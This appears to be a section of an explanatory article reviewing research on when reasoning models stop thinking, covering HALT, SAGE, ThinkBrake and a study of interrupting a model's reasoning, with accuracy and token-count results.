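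These examples stop where the model's own attempt went wrong, whereas the Sudoku and multiplication experiments used inserted errors. The researchers trained the models with LoRA, which Ye and colleagues had little success using to teach small models to correct mistakes. Stopping may be easier to teach than correcting because the model doesn't have to find the right step, but the two studies used very different models and tasks.

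In the maths and coding examples, the text before "Unsure from here" contains no errors, apart from any that the evaluator missed. The model therefore learns to predict when its next step will probably be wrong, but it never practises stopping after it has written a wrong step. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* doesn't test which hidden states trigger the phrase, so the model might be responding to the difficulty of the question more than to its uncertainty about the next step.

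In another version of HALT, the model finishes its answer but labels the doubtful part as "Uncertain". Ignoring the labelled parts improves correctness about as much as the ordinary version does, while the full answer is about as complete as one without HALT. Readers can decide whether to use the labelled parts, and may be able to check a line of code that the model could not.

### Reasoning that ends when the answer is ready

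Reasoning models often keep reasoning after they have found the right answer. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that such models can recognise when to stop, but that the usual way of picking tokens hides this ability.

To measure the extra text, they divide the step number at which the right answer first appears by the total number of steps. If the answer first appears at step 6 of 10, the ratio is 0.6. In one example, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. On a set of 500 competition problems, all three models tested kept writing after reaching the right answer in more than half of their correct responses.

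The ratio counts any later check as wasted. But the model has no answer key, and the same check might have caught an error in another solution. The answer might also appear by chance before the model has derived it.

Huang and colleagues then looked for shorter chains of thought with a variant of beam search. The software keeps m unfinished chains at once. It extends each with its 2m likeliest next tokens, then keeps the m chains with the highest average log-probability:

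Φ = (1/k) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | everything before it)

where k is the number of tokens so far. The search ends when a chain produces the token that closes the thinking.

The average can favour a path that ordinary decoding would miss. Suppose that the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" a probability of 0.4, and that the next two tokens on each path have these probabilities:

| Path | First token | Second token | Third token | Φ |
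|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", then more checking | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.63 |
| "So", then the end of thinking | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.38 |

If the software always picks the top-scoring token, it writes "Wait" and never reaches the second path. The search keeps both paths long enough to find that the second has the higher average score.

The researchers tested this on 100 competition problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Random sampling solved 84% using 3,419 tokens on average, and a search with four chains solved 92% using 2,609. When the search ranked chains only by the probability of their latest token, it stopped too early and solved 79%, but it reached 89% when it accepted an ending only if the closing token was among the more likely candidates.

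When the search found a good chain, the closing token usually ranked first among the candidates. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is confident about stopping. Some of that confidence may come from the search, because it keeps only chains to which the model assigns high probability. The search also compares several chains, which provides information that a model writing just one doesn't have. The results show that models give high average probability to some short, successful chains, which is weaker than showing that they know when to stop.

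### Teaching the shorter chains

The full method, called SAGE, searches over whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. Huang and colleagues also used it in reinforcement learning. Normally the model generates eight random responses to each training problem, but they generated two of the eight with SAGE. After training, the model needs no search. The table compares training with SAGE to the same training on eight random responses.

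| Model and test | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: usual training | Accuracy: with SAGE | Tokens: before | Tokens: usual training | Tokens: with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 91.6% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 3,871 | 3,219 | 2,141 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 38.4% | 38.0% | 12,540 | 10,123 | 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 93.6% | 95.0% | 5,640 | 4,470 | 3,015 |
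| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 18,342 | 13,981 | 10,052 |

SAGE shortened the responses by 45% to 48%, compared with 17% to 24% for the usual training. The differences in accuracy were small, and some were negative. The share of responses that continued past the right answer fell substantially. Because only two of every eight training responses changed, these results are good evidence that the shorter chains taught the models to finish sooner.

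### Comparing two probabilities

*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar stopping point without a search or any training. To estimate the possible gain, the team first ended Qwen3-4B-Thinking's thinking at every sentence boundary, had it answer each time and picked the best stopping point afterwards. Stopping there raised average accuracy by 8% and shortened the thinking by 72%.

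No real system could match this, because choosing the best stopping point requires knowing the right answer. Lucky guesses also inflate the test's results. If each of 30 stopping points had an independent 5% chance of producing the right answer by luck, there would be a 79% chance that at least one did. Neighbouring stopping points share most of their text, so the real effect of luck is probably smaller.

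ThinkBrake itself compares two tokens at the end of each sentence. It closes the thinking if

log [p(top token) / p(closing token)] ≤ τ

where the top token is the likeliest one that continues the reasoning. With τ = 0.1, the setting for most of the models, the closing token must be at least 90% as likely as the top token. If these have probabilities of 0.28 and 0.30, the logarithm is 0.07 and the model stops. If the closing token has only 0.25, the logarithm is 0.18 and the model continues. The rule is equivalent to adding a small fixed bonus to the closing token's score at the end of each sentence and then taking the top-scoring token.

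The table gives average accuracy on six maths and science tests and six tests of using software tools.

| Model | Maths and science, normal | Maths and science, ThinkBrake | Tools, normal | Tools, ThinkBrake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 84.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 81.6% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
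| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 51.2% | 46.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The rule shortened the thinking by 2% to 30% on average, but accuracy fell in seven of the 12 comparisons. The largest drop on a maths test was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 76.2% to 62.8%. The researchers had used this same model, on a different set of maths problems, to choose τ for the Qwen models.

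SAGE's results suggest one reason for ThinkBrake's limited savings. Huang and colleagues found that the closing token of a good short chain can have a fairly low probability on its own, so a rule that compares only two tokens may miss it.

Song and colleagues also tested NoWait, the ban on "Wait" and similar words, and found larger losses than the original study did. Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 68.3% to 56.7%, compared with a drop of about two percentage points in the original study. The lower score is 17 of 30 problems, so it may come from a single run.

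### Readiness and error

SAGE and ThinkBrake both help a model stop when it has an answer, and both were tested on benchmarks whose questions have correct answers. A model confident in a wrong answer could stop just as readily. If either method had ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the price of a book as soon as the model assumed a 25% discount, the response would have been shorter but no better supported.

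A model should close its thinking and answer when a signal indicates that its answer is ready. If the signal instead indicates a contradiction, the model may need to keep thinking, go back to an earlier step or decline. If its only way to stop is to close its thinking, it will normally write an answer next.

### The cost of stopping a model from outside

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when someone else stops a model's reasoning. They recorded a complete chain of thought for each maths or coding problem. Then they cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length, ended the thinking section and had the model answer. The main tests used three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, because the services for most commercial models don't allow this kind of interruption.

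Accuracy was generally lower when the reasoning was cut off earlier. The models also often continued reasoning in the answer, which Wu and colleagues call "reasoning leakage". On hard problems, an early cut could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual.

Leakage uses up much of the time that the interruption should have saved. Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens of thinking and a 500-token answer. Cutting the thinking off at 30% should reduce the total by 67%, from 10,500 tokens to 3,500. If leakage lengthens the answer to 5,000 tokens, the total is 8,000 and the saving is only 24%.

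The researchers prevented some of this by making the model start with its final answer in a fixed format. This shortened responses in maths but lowered accuracy. It had little effect in coding because the models continued their reasoning in code comments. The smallest Qwen3 model sometimes kept reasoning after giving its answer instead of producing the end token.

Wu and colleagues inserted a request to answer faster but let the model continue thinking. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones, largely because some models stopped thinking almost at once and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this "panic" and define it by how few tokens the model uses after the request.

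### Interruptions that correct the question

Wu and colleagues also used interruptions to correct the question. In one problem, a jury scores bands from 0 to y, and a later update changes the range to 1 to y. The two ranges in the prefix then conflict explicitly, and the model should follow the newer one. The models often detected the conflict but treated the update as doubtful and continued with the original range. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and results were worst when the update came late.

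A short note added to the reasoning, written as if by the model, removed the problem on the two easier maths sets. It stated that the update came from the user and that the reasoning needed to change. A differently worded version worked about as well. The note helped less on contest maths and coding. A few added words led the models to use information already in the prefix, as also happened when researchers appended "Wait" to a wrong answer.

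Shorter reasoning doesn't solve these problems. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-8B to reason in brief notes, its answers to coding problems were still more than six times their usual length after its reasoning was cut off at 30%. On contest maths, its rate of panic when asked to hurry rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing leakage, panic and ignored updates. Such training could also let the model write "Unsure from here".
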